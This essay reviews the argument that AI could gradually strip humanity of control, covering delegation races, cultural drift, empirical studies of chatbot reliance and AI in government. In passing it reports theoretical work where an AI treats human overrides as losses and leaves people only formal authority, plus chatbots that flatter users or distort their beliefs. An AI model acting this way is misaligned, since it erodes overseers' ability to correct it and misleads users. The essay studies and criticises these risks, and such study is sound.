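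The people making these decisions may not feel they are losing anything. In 80,000 Hours' account of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, the first adopters do well. A financial firm's AI traders beat human traders, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has all its legal powers, but it can't use them against the AI's advice without hurting the company.

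### A thousand organisations

Suppose 1,000 organisations each choose whether to delegate their decisions to AI. An organisation that delegates gains 5 units from cheaper and faster decisions. But it also stops training people who could make those decisions, so every organisation, including the one that delegated, loses 0.01 units of a shared ability to take decisions back.

An organisation that delegates gains 5 and loses only 0.01 from its own choice, so it comes out 4.99 ahead whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 delegate, each gains 5 and loses 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so it ends at −5.

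| How many delegate | Result for each that delegates | Result for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4.99 | −0.01 |
| 250 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| 500 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 999 | −4.99 | −9.99 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | – |

Each time an organisation delegates, it gains 5 but the thousand organisations together lose 10, so the group is worse off from the first delegation. Until 500 have delegated, though, those that did are better off than when they started and can truthfully report a success. Once everyone has delegated, an organisation that goes back alone falls from −5 to −9.99, so nobody wants to go first.

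The result depends on the numbers chosen. If each delegation cost every organisation 0.004 units instead of 0.01, universal delegation would leave everyone 1 unit better off, and I don't know of any measurement that could tell us which figure is closer to the truth. The example also assumes that the organisations choose once, without talking to one another, that no government can tax or forbid delegation, and that costs rise evenly with each delegation. Even at −5, all 1,000 organisations could get back to 0 by agreeing to stop, so they haven't yet lost control. To make the loss permanent, we'd have to add that going back gets harder the longer people go without practice.

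Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove something similar in a fuller model, in which the shared loss is customers' money. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The laid-off worker then spends less, which costs the firms in the market an amount *ℓ* between them. With *N* equal firms, the one that made the decision bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this. A further number, *k*, says how quickly tasks get harder to automate. As long as these come out between 0 and 1,

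- each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, and
- the share that would give the firms the highest joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, laid-off workers replace 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the market concerned. With the wage set to 1, *s* = 0.7 and *ℓ* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If *k* is also 1, a monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, each of two rivals 52.5%, and firms in a very crowded market close to 70%. The last figure is twice what would be best for the firms as a group, even before counting the harm to workers. The firms foresee this but automate that much anyway, because it is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do.

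So foresight alone may not stop a race, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. I'd be careful about using the model for more than that. In the model, over-automation hurts firms because they still sell to the people they lay off. In the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, firms would have found other customers, so they would no longer suffer this loss and their owners would lose their own reason to want restraint.

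Delegation can also help groups cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research on the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group avoids a shared disaster only if its members together contribute enough. In one simulation, players could either delegate or decide for themselves, and choosing a ready-made agent worked best in the long run. In the invented example, delegation might add to what the organisations share as well as use it up.

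In a single company, a finance director could add up the hidden costs of delegating to AI and stop it, but nobody has that job for humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do. At that scale, losing control can simply mean that many local decisions to delegate, often rational ones, have added up.

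Ending competition, through a monopoly or a binding treaty, might not be enough to prevent a loss of control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the same end state for a single AI agent that has no rivals and whose objective is human welfare, correctly specified. When people can override the agent, it counts each possible override as a loss, and its rational strategy can be to leave them with authority that is only formal. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real systems would behave this way.

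### How culture could drift

Culture changes partly by a kind of selection. People come up with songs, jokes, diets and political ideas, pass some of them on, and forget the rest. Until now, humans have done nearly all the inventing, passing on and choosing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over all three. AI systems already write, compose music and select what appears in people's feeds. As more AI systems read and learn from what other AI systems produce, they will increasingly determine which ideas survive.

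This could matter because, until now, ideologies have lasted only if their believers stayed alive and working. A movement that persuaded everyone to stop farming wouldn't last long, because its members would starve. In an economy that doesn't need human labour, a society could adopt an ideology of that kind, or the belief that people should make way for machines, without going bankrupt. Davidson rejects much of the argument but agrees with this part.

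But he also thinks people would have a strong counterweight as consumers. If they have most of the money, AI systems and their owners have to offer them something they like. People harmed by addictive or manipulative content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what consumers want to buy. His example is right-wing political discussion on US Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence people vastly richer than the people running them. Davidson responded that humans would still own the AI systems that made the content. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since humans also own the companies that produce clickbait now.

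Another participant in the same discussion doubts that producing the most content would be enough to win. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because witty writers were scarce and none on its own side was as funny. AI could make witty writing plentiful. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of all content, that might still provide as much good material as anyone has time to read, and people might well prefer it.

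I find the cultural part of the argument plausible as far as it goes, but its main claim is that an old constraint would disappear. We can infer from this that culture could go further wrong than before, though we can infer very little about the direction it would take.

### How trouble spreads

The fifth claim is that these systems influence one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising that make laws and public attitudes friendlier to replacing workers, which brings in more profit. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens who get their news from AI systems may find it harder to organise.

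Kulveit and colleagues use this to explain why the obvious remedies are weaker than they look. If people lose their wages, the state can pay them an income, but they would then depend on the state when it no longer needs them. One reply to Davidson compares a worker who loses her savings but can go on earning with a pensioner who loses his pension and may starve. Many people would be in the pensioner's position all their lives.

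Experts can easily miss this if each looks at only one system. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how people who study one part of society assume that a part they know less well will solve the problem. For example, an economist might count on the government to redistribute income, while a political scientist counts on voters having enough money and independence to keep the government honest. Each answer is reasonable, but each depends on the other, so they can't both be the safeguard that the rest of society relies on.

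But economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well now, and the links between them might keep things that way. Rich citizens can defend their votes, and voters can defend their incomes. Davidson raised this objection, and one of the paper's co-authors replied only that the feedback could easily run the other way. That seems true, but it makes the fifth claim conditional. The links would amplify a push in either direction, so the argument needs the first push, the replacement of human work, to be strong enough to overcome the forces that keep things as they are.

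The links also affect how errors spread. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail for different reasons. A bad harvest in one country or a bad idea in one church didn't usually cause the others to fail. If banks, ministries and newsrooms all relied on the same few AI models, they might make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Would people notice and stop it?

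Davidson thinks it helps that the process would be slow. People would see the problems develop, understand them much better than anyone can today, and have powerful AI to help solve them. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no such chance, so he would prioritize preventing those.

People can't respond to a loss of control they haven't noticed, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces such losses may be too subtle to detect before humans have ceded their authority. It calls for research into where the tipping points lie. One reader remarks that "gradual" makes most people think of decades, but AI progress could compress the process into months or a few years. Noticing the problem isn't always enough either, since in the example of the thousand organisations, it wouldn't help if everyone could see the table.

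Open resistance seems more likely than quiet acceptance. Kulveit gives the example of kings who kept their titles and lost their powers, but as another commenter observed, that change was far from smooth. Charles I of England tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. James II was driven out, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI.

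Jedlička complains that gradual accounts leave out the forces that would slow the decline, and gives more examples. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that feels threatened "reactance", and an AI system that manages people's lives could provoke a lot of it. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may also be better at organising than weavers were.

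Jedlička also objects to the idea that the loss would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and labour markets, and AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. I think this is a good reason to expect an uneven process but a weaker reason to expect a safe one, since countries that hold back on AI still have to trade and compete with countries that don't.

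Resistance may also fail. Jedlička says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose living depends on AI to form a bloc to defend it. He also concedes that events could unfold as the gradual accounts describe for an extended period before a revolt. His critique therefore makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that the decline would stop.

Davidson puts more trust in leaders and their AI advisers. He estimates that dozens of people control the few leading states and AI companies. If those people had truthful and very capable AI advisers, they would be told that their present course would lead to their losing power. So few players, dealing with each other repeatedly, should be able to reach an agreement that a thousand organisations could not.

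One of the co-authors can easily imagine leaders failing to reach an agreement. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for the AI system taking full control afterward. Once some leaders accept such a bargain, the others must too, or fall behind in the meantime. Even leaders who all want an agreement would have to decide how to divide its benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

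Steve Byrnes, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is undecided about whether AI advisers would help. One reason for hope is that people who learn that something terrible is coming will ask what they can do about it, and the AI can tell them. But he also proposes a half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI that serves their preferences won't create it for them. Someone may want a good future and also want to keep their beliefs undisturbed, and an adviser that respects the second wish is still obeying them. A developer could build an adviser that makes its users wiser, but the developer would then be deciding which of their wishes count, and the users would still have to want that kind of adviser.

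People who refuse good advice wouldn't necessarily doom everyone else. Another commenter argues that if even 1% of people listened to their advisers, that 1% could keep its share of influence over the future. Human control might shrink a hundredfold, but only once.

Someone who takes an AI's advice for years may also become less able to manage without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person with an AI system that can only advise her. As the system's influence on her grows, the results she could secure by ignoring it get worse, even though her goals never change. The paper measures her loss as the difference between what she could have attained with no adviser and what she can now expect, both judged by her original goals. This measure credits a benevolent adviser for the good it does, so a good adviser could leave her better off on balance but less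 able to manage without it. The model shows that control can pass to a system that only gives advice, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

I suspect advisers would do a lot to prevent disasters that nobody wants, such as mass starvation, but would be less useful against a slow loss that most users find pleasant. Davidson similarly says it is easier to believe that advisers would fail to warn people of a disappointing future than of their own deaths.

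### Everyone, or only most people?

Many critics accept that most people could lose their influence but doubt that everyone would. They argue that if AI systems obey their owners, the owners should end up with power. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods. According to a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger also see gradual disempowerment as a problem but not as an existential threat by itself.

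Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds if AI does roughly what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. It wouldn't hold if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He also doubts that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and an AI system aligned to the institution might bypass that person to keep serving it. Davidson asks why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

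Several readers wanted a concrete story, and Davidson tried to write one for the view he was arguing against. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. People prefer and buy AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. To keep up, people have to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they produce on aims of no value to humans and pass on the rest. Some people see what is happening, but others take their warnings as personal attacks. Nobody is going to die, so even the elites have little selfish reason to stop it. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because great cultural changes have often needed an older generation to die off, which may not happen if medicine is very advanced. The story also relies on AI systems being somewhat misaligned. When he assumed that alignment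 was solved, he had to suppose that companies would choose not to sell truthful AI.

I find the early steps of the argument the most convincing. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, and competition can push organisations to delegate more than is good for them as a group. The claims about culture and about trouble spreading between systems are plausible but uncertain. The least supported step is the last one, from most people having little say to nobody having any and nobody being able to get it back.

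The gap in that last step might make little difference to most people. Someone with no job, no savings and no vote that matters is about equally powerless whether forty executives make the big decisions or no human does. The difference matters more to their grandchildren, because executives can die, quarrel or change their minds.

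## Are people already handing decisions to AI?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that runs through whole economies and states, but it would have to start with individual people letting AI systems make particular decisions. Researchers can observe those decisions, and as of late 2026 have found people who let a chatbot write their messages to a lover word for word, and professional analysts who nearly always take the option their AI agent prefers. Conversations in which handing over a decision visibly goes wrong are rare. None of the studies measures how much influence people have over their society.

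### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of the four, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, she must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by leading her to think the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It could distort her value judgment if she sees the forest accurately but gives in to the view that economic needs come first, which she doesn't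 actually hold. It could distort her action if she knows the facts and cares about the forest but has no time, so she asks the chatbot to write her public comment and it doesn't express her position. She could still have written the comment herself, so a person can be disempowered in this sense without losing any ability.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody values or what she did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning that a conversation could lead to it. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, even if the patient gets exactly the treatment she wants. They counted a distortion as actual only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as a user coming back to say she regretted following the advice, or reporting that she had acted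 on a false belief.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Potential is severe when, for example, the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot, or a user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance or hands it many decisions in different parts of life.

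| What the chatbot could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none detected |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.018% is about 270. Sharma and colleagues point out that low rates can still involve many people. At the sample's rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

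The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The share was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

In the conversations about romance, the chatbot wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users sent the messages, often unchanged, and came back for the next one. In a group of about 50 cases, people had sent such messages to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, and some felt that "it wasn't me". Other users relied on the chatbot for almost everything, even whether to shower or eat first.

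The users mostly started this themselves. They asked for scripts and for verdicts on whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and they rarely argued with the answers. Most users with moderate or severe reliance had at least some working support from other people, though about a quarter had none.

### How far to trust the rates

The zero is the least informative number in the table, because the method detects a distorted value judgment only if the user notices it and says so in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted a chatbot's moral view will usually think of it as her own, so the stronger the influence, the less likely the method is to detect it. Experiments on moral advice can test for this influence more directly by checking whether people's judgments move towards the advice.

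Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low for a similar reason. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. But the ratings can also overcount. When the researchers looked for users who treated the chatbot as their master, the model also flagged users who made the chatbot call *them* master.

With rates this low, even rare mistakes matter. If the rating model wrongly found a distorted action in one harmless conversation in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 0.018% in the table. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. That is good agreement for spotting broad patterns, but the model could still rate as "moderate" what a person would call "mild".

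Researchers also have no comparison with advice from people. Friends have always told each other what to text back and whom to leave, and some of that advice is terrible. To learn whether chatbots make things worse, researchers would have to know how often advice from a sister or a magazine column leads someone to act against her own values.

The study measures distortion, which is narrower than delegation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which job to take, accepts its answer without thinking, and the answer happens to suit his values. He has deferred to the chatbot and handed over a large decision, but nothing has distorted his action. Sharma and colleagues say that deference need not disempower anyone, since children defer to their parents and some adults willingly give up authority to others. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how many decisions people hand over. They also rated each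 conversation separately, so they couldn't detect someone asking for advice on one small matter a day for a year.

### A rise with no known cause, and users who approve

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

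The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it was spread over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. People also talked more about personal topics as the year went on, but that can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within the riskiest topics too.

The rise may also reflect a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 40 (4%) have the potential for distortion and another 400 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model eliminates those 400 complaints, the rate becomes 40 out of 600, or 6.7%, although nobody has become more dependent. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the rise is a reason to keep measuring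 but not yet evidence of a trend among users in general.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. Once distortion had become actual, approval depended on whether the user had noticed. People who had adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Where people had acted or judged against their own values, and often said they regretted it, approval was far below average. (The rated conversations, unlike the week in December, did contain some signs of distorted value judgments.)

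Approval matters because developers train chatbots on people's preferences. They often use a preference model, a second AI model that predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts, each designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the winning answer took over the user's judgment. Training a chatbot on this model's scores would therefore not strongly encourage such answers, but it wouldn't discourage them either.

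Users may approve simply because they like getting a clear answer, and some of them may be right to want one, so the approval ratings don't prove that people like being misled. But since most of these users are satisfied, it is doubtful that dissatisfied users will correct the problem.

### What daily users say about it

Interviews in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) help explain that satisfaction. The researchers followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, the participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them, watched them at home and in their offices, and spoke to them again later.

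People most often reported that AI made them more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore who used a chatbot to draft emails and prepare for meetings believed that her male colleagues had begun to take her seriously and that her pay had risen as a result. The parent of an autistic child had learned enough to judge whether clinicians were worth listening to. These people don't describe losing decisions to AI, and some describe taking decisions back from people such as bosses and doctors.

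Mistakes did little to put them off. An American business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. She believed it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, which mattered much more to her than one ruined evening. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice said this hadn't broken his trust because he had never trusted it.

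Beacock and colleagues found that feeling more capable with a tool could outweigh even its serious failures, whereas researchers often assume that people use a tool as long as they trust it and stop when it lets them down. If feeling more capable commonly has this effect, a chatbot's errors reduce reliance on it less than one might expect.

Many participants still worried. One man caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". People felt stronger in their own lives but rarely felt they had more say over society. A German actor and writer said she couldn't stop AI's social effects. Both feelings can be accurate, because a chatbot can help every applicant write a better job application without giving any of them influence over how the company hires.

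People whose lives were unstable, because they had money troubles or little support from others, reported the largest gains. They also used chatbots for more sensitive matters and with fewer limits. Sharma and colleagues found that potential and actual distortion were both more common when users were vulnerable. The two studies looked at different people, so they can't show whether chatbots most often mislead those who feel most empowered. But the overlap makes it risky to treat feeling empowered as proof of being empowered, and Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that the feeling may not bring material benefits or lasting abilities.

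Their sample would favour positive accounts because it included only daily users, leaving out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. The participants judged the effects on their own lives, and the study had no similar group of non-users for comparison. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. The interviews took place before AI agents became ordinary products.

### Who makes the judgment calls at work?

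*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) tested the usual assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent does the laborious parts and the expert makes the important decisions. In the trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with the coding agent Claude Code. The analysis involved choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to read ambiguous evidence. The researchers randomly set which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

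Randomness is what makes this figure informative. Without it, analysts and agent might agree simply because both had spotted the better option. Suppose there are two options and a coin toss decides which one the agent favours. Analysts who ignored the agent would agree with it half the time, even if every one of them preferred the same option. Now suppose that in a share *s* of cases the agent's preference settles the matter, and in the remaining cases the analysts decide for themselves and agree with it half the time:

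*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86, so *s* = 0.72.

Under these simplified assumptions, the agent effectively made 72% of the choices. The analysts had final say over every choice, so they would still appear to be in charge on an organisation chart.

People who accept an AI's choice between two equally defensible options may not be doing anything wrong, since it makes sense to save their effort for something else. But according to Anthropic, close calls are where an expert's experience and values matter most. And if one model swayed a thousand analysts the same way, nobody comparing their reports would see a disagreement to investigate.

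In their 2026 experiments, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." The term would fit analysts who never considered the alternative, but not those who weighed both options and let the agent's arguments persuade them. The second group wasn't even deferring to the agent, because they had seen its reasons. The 86% figure doesn't show how many analysts were in each group. Because the study had 50 analysts and one agent, it is also uncertain how far the result applies to other professions, or to decisions with more at stake for the person making them.

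The trial seems to conflict with the conversation study, in which technical work looked almost harmless, because the researchers counted different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for decisions that express a person's values, and they rated help with technical tasks as no problem. Their scale therefore doesn't register a loss when an analyst lets an agent decide how to treat missing data, even though that choice can change a report's conclusion, and someone may cut a budget because of it. So the rate below 1% for software doesn't show that people make their own decisions in technical work.

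Evidence from whole workplaces is more limited. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on more than 20 companies in four industry groups. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, the workers in the study spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent pattern in how AI changed the skills that jobs required.

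We can't tell from the move alone whether the system now makes the decisions, because a supervisor may often change its plan or simply approve everything. Twenty-odd companies are also too few to represent an economy.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Passi, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh (2026), argues that human supervision of agents tends to weaken over time. Agents that keep asking for permission teach people to stop reading the requests, and long use of automation erodes the skills needed to notice mistakes. The argument draws on earlier work on automation rather than new measurements. It is compatible with what the MIT group found, because the skills a job requires can stay the same while the person doing it slowly loses them.

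### When losing a skill matters

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower people. Few people can still navigate by the stars, but those with satellite navigation get where they want to go. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for growths that might turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* reported that doctors who had got used to working with AI detected growths less often in colonoscopies done without it than they had before AI was introduced. This before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate lost skill from other changes over the same months, such as different patients or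 a heavier workload.

If the doctors did lose some of their skill, they lost some of their ability to see accurately, which is one of the kinds of skill that Sharma and colleagues say matter. Yet a doctor using the AI may see more than she ever did alone. Whether she is worse off depends on whether the system is available and whether she can tell when it has missed something. The same is true of navigation. Drivers can safely forget how to navigate by the stars because satellite receivers are cheap and a lost driver can ask someone the way, but a sailor whose only receiver had failed in mid-ocean would badly need that skill.

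So the claim holds for a single situation, which is all that Sharma and colleagues' definition covers, but it leaves out the future. If every doctor in a hospital works with AI and detects more growths than before, nobody there is disempowered today. But if none of them could work without AI, the hospital would find it harder to change suppliers, refuse a bad update or go back to working without it. In terms of the two worlds called Lease and Drift, people would have as much influence as before but be less likely to keep it.

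The doctors also still wanted to find every growth, and they could measure how well they were doing. For authorship of values, losing the skills Rousse describes, such as putting a vague unease into words, would be more worrying. A person who had lost those skills might have no measure like a detection rate to check and no memory of having done better. None of these studies tested for that loss.

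### From individuals to society

Chat logs, interviews, a trial and company visits can show that people let AI decide things, and sometimes why. They cannot show whether humanity is losing control of its institutions, because nobody in these studies was choosing a law, a war or a country's investments. Adding up the individual results would not help much, because a society's control over its institutions isn't the sum of its members' control over their own decisions. Millions of people could let chatbots write their love letters and still vote out a government. Or everyone could make their private decisions with great care while a few automated firms determined their options.

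Measuring the larger process would take different data. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and how policymakers and courts use it. There is separate evidence on official use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not say what level of these measures should cause alarm, so someone would still have to decide that.

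Such measurements are lacking, but there are expert opinions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study of 272 people who work on AI risk, questioning them in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons, without names, and could revise their own. The study covered the 24 risks in *The AI risk repository*. One of these, "loss of human agency and autonomy", includes the delegation of key decisions to AI, and 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

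For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. Loss of agency was not among the five risks they judged most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. If governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions, the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its estimated chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%.

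"Catastrophic" here includes much less severe harms than "existential catastrophe" does. It covers more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or comparable harm to something like democracy, and the world could recover from some of these.

The experts' comments suggest that they had quite different harms in mind. One gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, or 5% with precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in, which cheap measures seldom address. Another was thinking of suicides linked to chatbots that people had used for emotional support. A third feared that society would come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting agents to switch them off, and suspected that the next five years might be the only time to prevent this, even if the worst came later. They also disagreed about who was mainly responsible for acting, with one expert naming users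 and another naming developers.

These numbers are experts' beliefs, and they may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The numbers for loss of agency could also understate the risk, because a slow process may do little damage within five years and experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic cyberattack than a gradual loss of agency that becomes catastrophic.

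The ratings for a related risk, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, show the same difficulty. It came 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing something the severity scale didn't capture. The scale listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. It had no separate entry for losing the ability to run one's own life, so an expert who feared that had to fit it under another heading, such as human rights.

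## What changes when governments rely on AI to decide?

When a government lets an AI system choose who gets a contract or a prison sentence, the result binds people who never agreed to rely on the system, whereas a person who lets a chatbot pick her next job mostly lives with the result herself. Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have both announced ambitious plans for AI in government. Both say people will keep making the decisions, but that could be formally true even if AI systems did most of the choosing.

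### Who chooses before the minister signs?

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real influence is the ability to change how it turns out. Suppose an environment minister has the legal power to protect a valley that floods every few years, and her ministry uses AI to prepare the decision.

First, an AI system might rank the country's problems by scanning insurance claims and news reports, which could bring the valley's floods to the minister's attention but not a slowly falling water table. The system then generates options, such as higher dykes, a reservoir, or paying people to move. It summarises the evidence, which might reduce 3,000 letters from residents to "some local opposition". It sets a default by marking the reservoir as recommended and attaching a finished legal order. Finally, the minister approves the order. She could pick the dykes instead, but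 her staff would have to write a new order, and she would have to explain to the finance ministry why she had ignored the analysis.

Only the approval of a decision requires formal authority. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes the same gap between approving a decision and shaping it in companies, where a recruiter approves a shortlist or a credit officer studies a risk score. Bader argues that a signature shows who is accountable for a decision but not who shaped it, and that people routinely defer to the system when a deadline is close and challenging it takes extra work. Bader gives no figures for how often this happens. Ministers also face deadlines, so they may defer for the same reasons.

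Civil servants have always prepared most of the decisions ministers make. They write the options papers, and some have been very good at steering ministers towards the option they preferred. If AI took over this work, it would often reduce officials' influence more than the minister's. But officials disagree with one another, a parliamentary committee can question them, and they can resign in protest. Much of that disagreement would disappear if every ministry used the same AI model.

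### How much of the choice is hers?

Suppose a government has 200 possible flood plans, each equally likely at the start to become the final one. Information theory measures selection in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so choosing one plan from 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. An AI system that cuts the 200 plans to 3 does log₂(200/3) ≈ 6.1 bits of the selecting. The minister, who picks one of the three, does log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, about a fifth of the total.

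A recommendation further reduces her part in the decision. If she takes the recommended plan 86% of the time, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did, and each of the other two plans 7% of the time, her choice is so predictable that it adds only about 0.7 bits of information.

| What the AI does | Selection by the AI | Selection by the minister | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlists 20 plans | 3.3 bits | 4.3 bits | 57% |
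| Shortlists 3 plans | 6.1 bits | 1.6 bits | 21% |
| Shortlists 3 plans and recommends one | 6.9 bits | 0.7 bits | 9% |

The last row probably understates the minister's influence, because it counts the choice as the AI's even when she would have picked the recommended plan anyway. The assumption that all 200 plans were serious options matters more. If 190 of them were absurd, rejecting those took little influence. Choosing among the other ten takes 3.3 bits, and the minister's 1.6 bits are nearly half of that. Her share also grows if she wrote the criteria for the shortlist, or if she can send it back and ask for other plans.

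Bits also don't measure what is at stake. The three plans on her desk might differ only in the height of a wall, or they might differ in whether 4,000 people lose their homes.

### Why states have needed their citizens

Even if its ministers decide very little, a state may still look after its people as long as it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have always needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff government offices. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more responsive government partly to this dependence. A ruler who wants a motivated army and an educated workforce has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Most people also pay their taxes and obey the law without constant coercion, and governing would be much harder without their cooperation.

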